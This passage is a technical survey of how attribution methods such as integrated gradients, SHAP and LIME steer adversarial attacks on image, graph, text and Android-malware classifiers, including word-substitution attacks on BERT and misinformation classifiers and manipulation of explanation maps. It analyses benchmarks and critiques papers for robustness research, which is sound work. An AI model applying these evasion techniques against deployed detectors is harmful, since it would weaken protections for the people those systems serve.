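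IG can also be combined with other attacks. Huang and Kong replaced the gradient inside LinBP with straight-path IG, which raised the success rate at 16/255 from 85.1% to 94.1% with the same 3,000 evaluations. Averaging over darkened copies of the image therefore helps even when the attack already uses a modified backward pass.

### IG as an average over darkened copies

With a black baseline, the sign of IG has a simple interpretation. The baseline value is zero, so the IG formula becomes

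$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}(\alpha x)\, d\alpha$$

The point $\alpha x$ is a copy of the photograph at a fraction $\alpha$ of its brightness. If the pixel value $x_i$ is positive, multiplying by it cannot change the sign. With $m$ interpolation points,

$$\mathrm{sign}\big(\mathrm{IG}_i(x)\big) = \mathrm{sign}\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\Big(\tfrac{k}{m}\,x\Big)\right) \quad \text{for } x_i > 0$$

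TAIG therefore takes an ordinary sign step, using the average gradient over darkened copies of the image. Huang and Kong derive this and call it intensity augmentation. They describe the random path as darkening combined with noise.

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.6, and the score's derivatives with respect to it are 3, −1 and −0.5 at one third, two thirds and full brightness. Their average is 0.5, so IG is $0.6 \cdot 0.5 = 0.3$ and the attack darkens the pixel. A gradient attack would brighten the pixel, because the raw gradient is the derivative at full brightness, −0.5. If the pixel's value were 0.06 and the derivatives were the same, IG would be ten times smaller, but the step would be the same.

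The SIM paper doesn't mention attribution, but its method does nearly the same thing. SIM usually uses five copies of the image, at full, half, quarter, eighth and sixteenth brightness, and raises the average loss over them. By the chain rule, differentiating this loss with respect to the original image multiplies each copy's gradient by its brightness, so dark copies count for less than in IG. This can change the sign of the result for a single pixel. Applied to the three derivatives above, SIM's weights give $3\cdot\tfrac13 - 1\cdot\tfrac23 - 0.5 \approx -0.17$, the opposite sign from IG's result.

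Another difference is that SIM can change black pixels, while TAIG never does, because their IG is zero whatever the gradient. A dark pixel that TAIG has pushed down to zero also stays there, even if a later gradient would brighten it.

The equivalence weakens another explanation of why TAIG transfers. Huang and Kong argue that different networks rely on similar features, which IG identifies, so changing those features disrupts other networks too. They show that different networks have similar IG maps and that the attack changes the maps considerably. But the sign step discards the size of each attribution, so a decisive pixel and a nearly irrelevant one move by the same amount. The changed maps are also weak evidence because, by completeness, the attributions sum to the image's score minus the black image's score, so any attack that lowers the surrogate's score must change its map. Averaging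 over altered copies explains the results without assuming that the attack targets important features.

### What happens in a common benchmark

Momentum integrated gradients (MIG) put IG in place of the gradient in MI-FGSM's running sum and step against the sign of that sum:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\mathrm{IG}(S_y, x_t)}{\|\mathrm{IG}(S_y, x_t)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x_t - \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big)$$

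The factor $x_i$ now enters the sum before the attack takes the sign, so it could in principle affect the direction. For most pixels it can have little effect, because $x_i$ barely changes during the attack. With a limit of 16/255, for example, a mid-grey pixel stays between about 0.44 and 0.56. MIG should therefore behave almost exactly like SIM with momentum.

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues tests this prediction. As in the earlier comparison of FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM, the surrogate is ResNet-50, the limit is 16/255 and there are 1,000 images. Each attack takes ten steps. The average covers 13 models: ResNet-50 itself, three other convolutional networks, four vision transformers and five defences. The success rates are in per cent:

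| Attack | How it obtains its gradients | Inception-v3 | ViT | Average of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | momentum only | 37.4 | 14.5 | 38.3 |
| MIG | IG with momentum | 52.1 | 24.8 | 47.9 |
| SIM | darkened copies | 52.1 | 24.5 | 47.9 |
| VMI-FGSM | variance tuning | 57.3 | 31.9 | 52.7 |
| MuMoDIG | IG over several paths | 79.9 | 45.4 | 65.2 |
| MEF | search for flat regions of the loss | 91.4 | 68.4 | 77.5 |
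| OPS | many transformations and perturbations | 98.7 | 90.6 | 91.2 |

MIG and SIM have the same average success rate and differ by at most 1.2 points on any of the 13 models, as expected if they are essentially the same attack. Both are about ten points better than momentum alone. Averaging gradients over darkened copies of the image therefore helps, but treating that average as an attribution doesn't improve the attack further.

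Including the surrogate raises every average slightly but doesn't change the conclusions. Without it, the averages are 33.1% for plain momentum, 43.6% for MIG, 43.5% for SIM, 62.5% for MuMoDIG and 90.4% for OPS. The gain from IG also depends on the target model. MIG beats plain momentum by 22 points on Visformer, one of the transformers, but by only 0.6 points on an adversarially trained network.

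NAA, which approximates attributions for the neurons of a middle layer, averaged 40.5%, only about two points above plain momentum.

The benchmark gives every attack the same number of steps, but some attacks compute more gradients per step than others. Ten steps take 10 gradient evaluations with MI-FGSM, 50 with SIM using its usual five copies, and 200 with MIG using a typical 20 interpolation points. If the benchmark used similar settings, SIM matched MIG with a quarter of the computation. OPS also computes many gradients per step, so part of its lead may come from extra computation.

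The two comparisons give conflicting results for variance tuning, which beats MIG in this benchmark but loses to straight-path IG in Huang and Kong's test at equal budgets. The benchmark combines variance tuning with momentum over ten steps, while Huang and Kong ran it for many more evaluations. Small differences between such methods can easily depend on the settings.

### Does IG transfer because it is implementation invariant?

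Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, used MIG to study transfer between many networks. They explain MIG's success by implementation invariance, the axiom that networks computing the same function must get the same attributions. This explanation doesn't work because a convolutional network and a transformer generally compute different functions, so the axiom doesn't determine whether their attributions agree. The raw gradient also satisfies the axiom, yet attacks based on it transfer poorly.

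Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) offer a more plausible reason in *DMS*. They observe that IG is more similar across networks than the raw gradient is. This also fits the averaging explanation, because averaging can remove irregularities in the gradient that are specific to one network.

The experiments by Awad and colleagues also show that the choice of surrogate can matter more than the choice between IG and a gradient. They built standard and adversarially trained versions of 36 architectures. From these they chose four small architectures as surrogates, in both versions, and attacked larger networks with MIG at a limit of 16/255, using 2,000 images. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on the altered images in per cent, so a lower number means a stronger attack:

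| Surrogates | Standard targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.9 | 48.1 |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6 | 13.2 |

Switching to adversarially trained surrogates lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained targets by 35 points. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, replacing plain momentum with MIG barely affected an adversarially trained target. The experiments use different networks and measures, so their figures are not directly comparable. Still, once a better surrogate exists, using it requires no additional gradients per attack.

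Because of the computation IG needs, Awad and colleagues ran MIG on only 1,600 images in a separate evaluation of each network's robustness, compared with 50,000 for PGD. They also saved computation by running MIG once with a limit of 5/255 and clipping the result to get attacks with smaller limits.

### Why an arbitrary baseline misdirects the attack

The equivalence with darkened copies holds only if the baseline is black. If the baseline is brighter than the image at a pixel, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is negative and flips the sign, as it does for gradient times input with a grey baseline.

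Suppose a pixel has the value 0.4 and the score rises by 2 per unit of brightness at every brightness level. To lower the score, an attacker should darken the pixel. With a black baseline, IG is $(0.4 - 0)\cdot 2 = 0.8$, so stepping against its sign darkens the pixel. With a baseline of 0.7, IG is $(0.4 - 0.7)\cdot 2 = -0.6$, so the same step brightens the pixel and raises the score.

If each baseline pixel has a random value between 0 and 1, the factor is negative for a pixel of value $x_i$ with probability $1 - x_i$. For a pixel of 0.4, the sign is wrong 60% of the time even if the average gradient is exactly right. The attack therefore moves most bright pixels in the right direction but most dark pixels in the wrong one. A white baseline flips every sign except for white pixels, which get no attribution. The attacker could correct for this by stepping the other way, but no single correction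 works when the baseline is brighter than the image in some places and darker in others.

Averaging over many baselines can therefore move many pixels the wrong way in an attack, even though it removes the blind spot for black pixels from an explanation.

MuMoDIG uses several baselines but keeps the signs intact. To make a baseline, it divides the range of pixel values into intervals and rounds each pixel down to the bottom of its interval. No baseline pixel is then brighter than the corresponding image pixel, so $x_i - x'_i$ is never negative. Varying the intervals produces different baselines and therefore different paths.

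A simpler solution would be to drop the factor and use the average gradient along each path. The result would no longer be an attribution, because it would not sum to the change in the score, but a sign step doesn't need this property. Dropping the factor would also let the attack change pixels that equal their baseline values.

The same mistake can arise from ordinary image preprocessing. Many networks expect images with the average colour of the training data subtracted, so an array of zeros represents that average colour, not black. An attacker who uses zeros as the baseline would flip the sign of every value below the average without noticing.

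### What extra gradients buy

An attacker with spare computation can use more interpolation points or more varied copies of the image. More interpolation points seem to add little, since going from 20 to 70 hardly changed TAIG's success rate.

A likely reason is that the points on one path are too similar, because each is the same photograph at a different brightness. A resized, shifted or rotated copy makes the surrogate use different parts of its calculation, which can help identify changes that work under many conditions.

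Huang and Kong's random path shows that varying the image copies more can make IG attacks stronger. Both versions of TAIG used 3,000 evaluations at the largest limit, but adding noise to the points along the path raised the success rate from 63.8% to 88.2%. The noisy path matches the raw gradient less closely, so the gain doesn't come from a more accurate local direction.

The input transformations in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues vary widely in strength. Resizing and padding the image at random averaged 49.6%, slightly better than MIG. Shuffling and rotating blocks of the image averaged 74.0%, distorting it elastically averaged 74.4%, and learning which transformations to combine averaged 76.4%. Shuffling and rotating blocks gained 35.7 points over plain momentum, while MIG gained 9.6, although some of the difference may come from unequal numbers of gradients. Wang and colleagues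 conclude that transforming parts of an image separately usually helps more than transforming the whole image in the same way, as darkening does.

MuMoDIG's 65.2% clearly improves on MIG, but it doesn't show that integration paths are especially useful, because using several paths also gives the attack more varied copies to average over. Five other attacks in the benchmark's gradient-based group did better. One of them, MEF, averaged 77.5% by looking for adversarial examples in flat regions, where the loss stays high when the image changes slightly.

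One could test whether IG helps beyond augmentation by attacking with the same transformed images, with and without an integration path, and computing the same number of gradients each time. If the path gives no advantage, the attacker might as well use the transformed images alone.

### Using IG to choose which pixels to change

An attack can use IG only to choose which input values to change. *IWA* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) computes IG once on the original input and ranks the input values by attribution. It then changes only the highest-ranked values, using ordinary gradients to lower the correct class's logit while a penalty keeps the changes small. This avoids the sign problem because IG never determines whether to raise or lower a value.

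In one version, the attacker decides in advance how many values to change. On MNIST digits, changing 55 of the 784 pixels succeeded over 90% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the same success rate took about 190 of the 3,072 colour values. Another version changes one value first, then adds the next in the ranking until the classifier makes a mistake. On CIFAR-10, this succeeded for 83.2% of images. PGD succeeded more often, but it and the other gradient attacks changed about ten times as many values.

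These results show that the attack can succeed with few changes, but not that IG is responsible. FGSM and PGD normally alter every value they can, so any method that limits the number of changes will compare well on this measure. Wang, Liu and colleagues did not isolate IG's contribution by running the same attack with values ranked by the raw gradient.

Zhu and colleagues use IG to correct for rounding, which can undo some of an attack. Attacks usually produce fractional pixel values, but ordinary image files store whole numbers from 0 to 255. Their method, DMS, first rounds each value up or down according to the sign of the loss gradient. If the attack still fails, DMS uses IG to select 20% of the values to raise by one and another 20% to lower by one.

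The CIFAR-100 experiments covered seven attacks on each of three networks. Rounding to the nearest whole number reduced one attack's success rate on Inception-v3 to 24.1%. Rounding by the gradient's sign raised it to 99.2%, and adding integrated gradients (IG) raised it to 99.3%. IG improved on gradient rounding in seven of the 21 combinations, by at most 0.6 percentage points. In 12 others, gradient rounding had already reached 100%.

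The baselines that DMS uses make IG almost identical to a gradient. To decide which values to raise, DMS uses a baseline in which every value of the image is one step brighter, so the difference $x_i - x'_i$ is −1 except where a value is already at the maximum. To decide which to lower, it uses a baseline one step darker, so the difference is +1. Each attribution is therefore the average gradient over one brightness step, multiplied by a known sign. The raw gradient would probably select nearly the same pixels with one evaluation.

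### SHAP values as the direction of an attack

Mollard, Becker and Röhrbein (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values*, replace the gradient with SHAP values and make the size of each change depend on the size of the attribution. They compared this attack with FGSM on four image datasets, using the iterated version of FGSM. The table shows the share of images that each network misclassified after the attack:

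| Dataset | Network | FGSM limit (pixel range 0 to 1) | FGSM (%) | SHAP attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal faces | small, 76,000 parameters | 0.2 | 52 | 73 |
| Cats and dogs | EfficientNetB7, 66 million parameters | 0.01 | 98 | 89 |
| MNIST digits | small, 450,000 parameters | 0.2 | 34 | 60 |
| Human faces | small, 76,000 parameters | 0.2 | 69 | 98 |

The SHAP attack caused more errors than FGSM on three datasets and fewer on the one with a large network. However, Mollard and colleagues matched the strength of the two attacks by eye, adjusting each until its changes were barely visible or, for the digits, similarly visible. FGSM limits how far it moves each value, whereas the SHAP attack can move a few values much further. We can't tell from these figures which attack causes more errors for the same maximum change or the same total change.

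The FGSM results are also surprisingly weak. A limit of 0.2 is 51/255, more than three times the usual limit for photographs, yet FGSM fooled the small animal classifier on only about half the images. Mollard and colleagues suggest that the gradients were uninformative, perhaps because they had nearly vanished, and they found cases where FGSM increased the classifier's confidence. When a classifier is almost certain of the correct class, the gradient of its loss can be too small to compute reliably. An attacker can often avoid this by differentiating the logit instead of the loss, so a fair comparison should include a gradient attack that uses the logit.

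Mollard and colleagues did not match the attacks for compute either. A 64-by-64-pixel animal photograph has 12,288 colour values, so estimating Shapley values by sampling takes 12,288 forward passes for a single ordering. Faster estimators exist for neural networks, but even Deep SHAP needs a backward pass for each reference image it averages over. With the same number of gradients, the gradient attack could average over transformed images or restart from several points.

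The rule itself has a problem with signs. If $\phi_i$ is the SHAP value of pixel value $x_i$ and $a$ sets the strength of the attack, it is

$$x_i^{adv} = \begin{cases} x_i - a\,|\phi_i| & \text{if } x_i \ge 1-h \\ x_i + a\,|\phi_i| & \text{if } x_i \le h \end{cases}$$

The rule applies only where $|\phi_i|$ exceeds a threshold, usually twice the standard deviation of the SHAP values. Mollard and colleagues recommend setting $h$ between 0.2 and 0.3, so the attack changes only very bright and very dark values. With their suggested starting strength, a value exactly at the threshold moves by 0.1, or about 25/255.

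Because the formula uses only the size of $\phi_i$, it darkens every influential bright pixel and brightens every influential dark one. In their text, Mollard and colleagues instead describe moving pixels that support the class towards the middle of the brightness range, and pixels that oppose it towards black or white. A bright pixel with a negative SHAP value should therefore get brighter according to the description but darker according to the formula.

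They base the attack on a pattern in all four datasets, where pixels of medium brightness have SHAP values close to zero and the values spread out towards black and white. They take this to mean that medium pixels have little influence, but the pattern could equally come from the baseline. In a linear model with interventional SHAP values, $\phi_i = w_i(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$, where $w_i$ is the weight and $\bar{x}_i$ is the pixel's average value. A pixel at its average value gets zero attribution even if its weight is large, and an attacker could still change the score by changing that pixel's brightness.

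By the same formula, if a bright pixel is above its average and has a positive SHAP value, its weight is positive, so darkening it lowers the score. If its SHAP value is negative, its weight is negative, so brightening it lowers the score. The rule described in words gets both cases right because it uses the pixel's brightness to undo the factor $x_i - \bar{x}_i$ and recover the sign of the weight, which in a linear model is the sign of the gradient.

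## Do attributions help when features can only be switched or replaced?

For features that are either present or absent, the gradient at the starting point can give a very poor estimate of a change's effect, and integrated gradients (IG) can correct part of the error. On small graphs, ranking changes by IG caused slightly more misclassifications than ranking them by the gradient. For text, more elaborate methods have rarely improved on the ranking obtained by deleting each word in turn.

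### When the smallest change is a large one

An image attack can change a pixel by 1/255 of its range, and the gradient approximates the effect of such a small step well. But an edge in a social network either exists or doesn't, an app either requests permission to send text messages or doesn't, and an attacker who changes a word has to replace it with another. The smallest possible change to a yes-or-no feature, from 0 to 1 or back, covers its whole range. Using the gradient to estimate the effect of that change means assuming that the slope at the starting point stays the same all the way.

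Take the score $f(x) = \min(1, 2x)$, which rises with slope 2 until $x = 0.5$ and is flat after that. If the feature is present, the derivative is 0, so the gradient estimates that removing it changes nothing, but the score falls by 1. If the feature is absent, the derivative is 2, so the gradient estimates that adding it raises the score by 2, which is twice the true change. IG averages the derivative between 0 and 1 and gets exactly 1. The integral depends only on the scores at the two ends, so this works even though half a permission is meaningless in practice.

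Two forward passes, one with a feature and one without, give the same answer about that feature as integrated gradients (IG), and together they take about as much computation as a single gradient evaluation. IG is therefore only worth using here if it can assess many features at once.

To do that, IG has to move all the features along the path together, so its attribution for a single feature is no longer exact. The table shows two scores with two interacting features, both present at the start. The IG baseline is $(0,0)$.

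| Score | Features removed | True fall | Gradient's estimate | IG's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ (one is enough) | $x_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| | both | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $x_1x_2$ (both are needed) | $x_1$ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| | both | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In this example, IG correctly predicts how the score changes when the attacker removes every feature, as completeness guarantees, but not when the attacker removes only one. The gradient is correct for one feature because each score is linear in $x_1$ when $x_2$ is fixed. With both curvature and interactions, either method can be more accurate. Completeness covers only the total change from removing every feature, so it doesn't guarantee that IG is accurate for an attacker who changes three edges out of thousands.

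### Ranking the edges of a graph

In *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) attacked graph convolutional networks, which classify each node using its own features and those of its neighbours. One of their datasets, Cora-ML, has 2,708 scientific papers as nodes and 5,429 citations as edges. Each paper's features record which of 1,433 words it contains, and the network predicts the paper's topic.

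To find edges to remove, the attack computes IG along a path from a graph with no edges to the actual graph. To find edges to add, it starts the path from a graph with every possible edge. The usual IG formula would multiply the second set of attributions by −1, because each missing edge is 0 in the input and 1 in the baseline. Wu and colleagues multiply by 1 instead, so the sign shows the effect of adding the edge. This avoids the sign problem that image attacks have with bright baselines. The attack ranks word features in the same way, then makes the highest-ranked changes until it reaches its limit.

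Wu and colleagues compared this ranking with one based on the raw gradient, using 100 random nodes from each of three datasets and retraining the network on each altered graph. The network correctly classified 4%, 6% and 4% of the nodes after the gradient-based attacks, and 0%, 1% and 1% after the IG-based ones. IG therefore did better, with 2 of the 300 nodes classified correctly against 14, but there was little room to improve on the gradient.

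The advantage disappeared under a simple defence, which deletes edges between nodes that share no features before training the network. In a test with 40 nodes per dataset, 75% of Cora-ML nodes remained correctly classified after the IG attack and 77.5% after the gradient attack. On Citeseer, another citation network, the figures were 80% and 77.5%, so the two attacks differed by one node on each dataset. Nettack, an earlier attack that chooses its changes greedily, beat both on Cora-ML, leaving only 60% of nodes correctly classified. All these attacks tend to connect the target to dissimilar nodes, and the defence removes those edges.

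Wu and colleagues also compared the attributions for one node with the true effects of removing its surrounding edges one at a time. IG with 20 points looked much closer to those effects than the gradient did, but this was a visual comparison of a single example.

Wu and colleagues give no running times for the attack, but we can estimate how much computation it takes. If all edges move along the path together, 20 points for each of the two baselines take 40 gradient evaluations, which score all 3.7 million possible edges in Cora-ML. Testing every edge separately would take 3.7 million forward passes. An attacker who changes only edges attached to the target has 2,707 candidates, and testing those takes about as much computation as 1,350 gradient evaluations. IG therefore takes much less computation than exhaustive testing, though it takes 40 times as many gradient evaluations as the raw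 gradient. Harder nodes take more because the attack adds points until the result is stable.

### Later tests on graphs

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?*, criticise this method as requiring too much computation for anything but small graphs. They describe it as calculating several gradients for each edge, which would be impractical for millions of edges. Their own attack first uses the gradient to select 64 candidate edges. For these alone, it makes a more careful estimate by averaging the gradient at five points between the edge being absent and present, then changes the edge with the largest estimated effect.

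If each edge moves separately, this average approximates the difference between two loss values, which forward passes give exactly. Testing all 64 candidates directly takes 65 forward passes, about as much computation as 32 gradient evaluations. Liu and colleagues process 16 candidates at a time and need only 20 gradient evaluations, but this introduces a small error when edges in a batch interact. The integral therefore saves a modest amount of computation.

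It also adds little to the attack, which changed up to 5% of the edges to lower a network's accuracy on the whole graph. Across eight combinations of dataset and network, leaving out the candidate selection and averaging raised the network's accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points. Leaving out momentum, which needs no extra gradients, raised it by 0.9 points.

*HyperAttack* (2023) similarly uses gradients as a first filter and IG for the final choice, on hypergraphs, where one edge can connect more than two nodes. But IG is not always better than repeated gradients. *Neighboring Backdoor Attacks on Graph Convolutional Network* (2022) tested attacks that attach designed nodes to a target to make the network assign it a chosen label. The FGSM and PGD versions found better features for these nodes than the IG version did. Because this task differs from choosing edges, the result qualifies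 Wu and colleagues' finding but doesn't contradict it.

### Ranking the words of a text

Most attacks on text classifiers first rank the words by importance, then try replacements for each word in that order until the classifier makes a mistake. The standard ranking method is occlusion, which deletes one word at a time and takes one forward pass per word. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) instead approximates all the deletions with one gradient evaluation, by multiplying each word's embedding (the vector that represents it in the network) by the gradient.

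*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compared rankings while keeping the permitted replacements the same. The table shows results for attacks on the language model BERT using 1,000 Yelp reviews and three sources of replacement words. Each cell gives the success rate in per cent, then the average number of model calls per successful attack.

| Order in which the attack tries words | Similar word vectors | HowNet database | WordNet dictionary |
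|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.9 (61) | 72.3 (279) | 53.9 (118) |
| Size of the gradient | 33.2 (55) | 77.6 (189) | 53.7 (94) |
| Effect of deletion | 33.7 (189) | 91.9 (364) | 54.3 (238) |
| No fixed order; test every word at each step | 39.5 (810) | 93.2 (3,668) | 63.2 (1,480) |

Ranking words by deletion clearly beats ranking them by gradient only with HowNet. With WordNet, a random order does about as well as either ranking. Only testing every word at each step brings a real gain there, and it takes about six times as many calls as deletion. Ranking still helps the attack change fewer words. When substitutes were chosen by word-vector similarity, the attack changed 8.2% of the words in random order, 6.9% with deletion and 6.2% with the gradient.

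The gradient ranking can also do worse than a random order. On sentence pairs from the SNLI dataset, with HowNet replacements, attacks succeeded 68.4% of the time with the gradient ranking and 82.6% with a random order. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) points out that this ranking uses the gradient's size but ignores its direction. A word can have a large gradient even if none of its synonyms lies in a direction that lowers the score.

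*A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) objects to deletion because removing a word changes the meaning of the sentence, so it isn't clear whether the missing word or the altered sentence lowered the score. Deletion is also slower. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) found that an attack ran about twice as fast when a gradient ranking replaced deletion. Call counts don't reflect that a gradient ranking needs access to the model's internals, so *WADBERT* (2026) warns against comparing them directly with those of black-box attacks.

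An attacker without that access can save calls by testing groups of words first. In *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025) find the most influential sentence, then search it for the most influential words. On film reviews averaging 215 words, this cut calls from 425 to 362 against the small language model DistilBERT, while success fell only from 99% to 98%, but it saved no calls against Llama 3. The saving is limited because only about half of the 425 calls go to ranking the 215 words by deletion, and the rest go to testing replacements.

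### Do LIME, SHAP or IG rank words better?

Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, compared LIME with a ranking that masks one word at a time. They scored the attacks on success and on how similar the altered text was to the original. LIME scored higher in three of seven comparisons and took 1.7 to 7.5 times as many model calls in all seven. Its clearest success was on a fact-checking task with BERT, where it raised the score from 0.78 to 0.80 and the number of calls from 733 to 5,520. In rumour detection, the attack succeeded 70% of the time with LIME and 90% with masking.

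These tests were small, and the scores are automatic measures of similarity. People who judged a sample of the altered texts, nearly all from attacks on a different classifier, found that only 7% preserved the original meaning. Small differences in the automatic scores are therefore weak evidence of which ranking produces better adversarial examples.

IG has another problem with words, because a straight line between two embeddings passes through points that don't represent any word. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) describes two alternatives. One is a path that bends to stay closer to real words. The other is a separate path for each word that starts from a mask symbol and leaves the other words fixed. With the second, completeness means that the word's total attribution equals the change in the score when the mask replaces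 it. An attacker can get that number from one forward pass per word, without computing an integral.

Neither Yoo and colleagues nor Fazla and colleagues tested IG or SHAP. *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (2024) tested both, but measured how strongly explanations respond to adversarial text, not whether they help create it. On that measure, LIME, SHAP and gradient times input did well, and the plain gradient did worst. But in tests that erase words, the plain gradient mostly did better than gradient times input and IG. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) found that a gradient ranking was better than an attention ranking at locating words that an attack had already changed.

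Even a perfect ranking of words might not help an attack much. *PivotAttack* (2026) first searches for a set of words to target, with a limit of 100 model calls. When it targeted random words instead, its success rate fell from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp reviews and from 50.6% to 46% on film reviews.

### Do evenly spread attributions mean a robust classifier?

Attributions could also help a defender identify vulnerable classifiers without running an attack. If a malware detector relies on a few features, an attacker may need to change only a few. Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, tested whether detectors with more evenly spread attributions are harder to fool. The detectors use over a million yes-or-no features, such as permissions and references to system functions. The attacker can only add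 features, because removing them could break the malware.

They measured evenness in two ways. If $r$ is the list of $m$ attributions and $F(k)$ is the share of their total absolute size that belongs to the $k$ largest, the measures are

$$E_1 = \frac{2}{m-1}\Big[m - \sum_{k=1}^{m}F(k)\Big], \qquad E_2 = \frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{\sum_i |r_i|}{\max_i |r_i|}$$

$E_1$ and $E_2$ both equal 1 if all attributions are the same size. For attributions of 8, 4, 2 and 2, $E_1$ is 0.58 and $E_2$ is 0.5. If only one of the four is nonzero, $E_1$ is 0 and $E_2$ is 0.25.

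To measure robustness, Melis and colleagues calculated $e^{-\text{loss}}$ for each attacked app and averaged it over attacks that add different numbers of features. The table shows the correlation between this measure and $E_1$ across malware samples, using IG with a zero baseline. A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin.

| Classifier | Drebin apps, 2010–2012 | Tesseract apps, 2014–2016 |
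|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Ridge regression | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Linear SVM | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Linear SVM with a limit on each weight | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Nonlinear SVM | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Most of these correlations are substantial, but the 0.18 is weak enough that it could be due to chance. The raw gradient did poorly on the nonlinear SVM, with correlations of 0.04 on the Drebin apps and −0.78 on the Tesseract apps. Only the nonlinear SVM really tests IG, because the other four classifiers are linear. For a linear classifier, IG with a zero baseline equals gradient times input, and the raw gradient is the same for every app, so it cannot correlate with anything. On the nonlinear SVM, IG reached 0.89 on the Drebin apps, and gradient times input reached 0.80 with a single gradient evaluation.

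The linear results may also have a simpler explanation. With a zero baseline, a feature that an app lacks gets zero attribution, so the evenness measures don't cover the features an attacker could add. In a linear model, adding a feature lowers the score by the same amount for every app that lacks it, so differences in robustness between apps must come mostly from their scores before the attack. Apps with evenly spread attributions may tend to have more suspicious features and therefore higher scores. Comparing apps with similar initial scores would show whether evenness is still related to robustness.

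The better evidence that evenness protects a classifier comes from limiting an SVM's weights, which forces it to spread its decision over more features. On average, an attacker had to add more than 20 features to fool this SVM, but it detected slightly less malware than the other classifiers without an attack. Melis and colleagues restrict their conclusions to attacks that change a few yes-or-no features, so the measures may not work for images, where an attacker can change every pixel a little.

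## What does it take to optimise an attribution itself?

To optimise an attribution, a program has to differentiate it. IG is itself computed from gradients, so differentiating it requires second derivatives. In a network built from ReLUs, automatic differentiation returns zero for the derivative of the raw gradient and an incomplete derivative for IG. Replacing each ReLU with a smooth curve gives usable derivatives, but each optimisation step then takes at least twice as many gradient evaluations as computing the attribution alone. Optimising Shapley values estimated by sampling requires only first derivatives.

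### Testing explanations and training for stability

There are two reasons to differentiate an attribution. One is to test whether a small change to the input can alter the explanation while the prediction stays the same, which would matter to a doctor who relies on a heat map. The other is to train networks whose explanations don't change so easily.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, ran the test with a target map $A^t$, taken from a different photograph. They searched for an altered image $x^{adv}$ that minimises

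$$\|A(x^{adv}) - A^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|S(x^{adv}) - S(x)\|^2$$

The loss has two terms. The first pulls the explanation towards the target, and the second keeps all the class outputs close to their original values. Six attribution methods, including the raw gradient, IG and a version of LRP, were each tested on 100 ImageNet photographs with the VGG-16 network. After a few thousand steps of gradient descent, the maps closely resembled their targets for all six methods. The predicted class never changed, and the outputs typically moved by about 0.001.

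An unstable explanation isn't necessarily wrong. The gradient of $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ is 1 at $x = 0.99$ and 0 at $x = 1.01$, and both values are correct. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) object that the usual tests largely ignore differences in the model's outputs, and they want a measure that reveals weaknesses of the attribution method rather than of the network. Completeness partly supports their objection, because if an altered image keeps its class but its score drops, a correct IG map has to change. Tests that only require the same predicted class have this problem, while Dombrowski and colleagues' second term largely avoids it.

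### Why ReLU networks give no signal

Gradient descent on the first term needs the derivative of every attribution with respect to every input value. If the attribution is the raw gradient, these are the second derivatives $\partial^2 S/\partial x_i \partial x_j$, which form the Hessian matrix. A ReLU network's logit is linear between kinks, so its second derivatives are zero between kinks and undefined at them. Automatic differentiation returns zero in both cases, so the search never leaves its starting point, even if the attribution map is completely different just across the nearest kink.

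Probabilities and losses are a partial exception, because the softmax that turns logits into probabilities is curved. Their second derivatives are generally nonzero, but capture only the curvature of that last step and still miss the kinks.

Dombrowski and colleagues replaced each ReLU with a smooth approximation, the softplus function:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big)$$

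The slope of softplus rises gradually from 0 to 1 around $z = 0$, where the function's second derivative is $\beta/4$. For large $\beta$, softplus is almost identical to a ReLU. They ran the search on the softplus copy and then checked the altered image on the original ReLU network, so the reported changes occur in the original network's explanations.

The same substitution can also make explanations more stable. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that, in a softplus network, the normalised gradients at two nearby inputs with the same score differ by at most $\beta C$ times the distance between the inputs along the surface of equal score, where $C$ depends on the weights. A smaller $\beta$ lowers this limit, and a value around one worked well in their experiments. Computing the explanation this way takes one gradient evaluation, while SmoothGrad, which had a similar effect, typically takes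 10 to 50. However, the map then describes a slightly different network. With $\beta = 1$, for example, the gradient of $f$ at $x = 2$ is 0.27 instead of 0.

SmoothGrad has a useful second derivative even when the network itself doesn't. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, show that it equals the gradient of a blurred version of the model, and that the blurred model's second derivatives follow from scores alone. For a single feature with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the formula is

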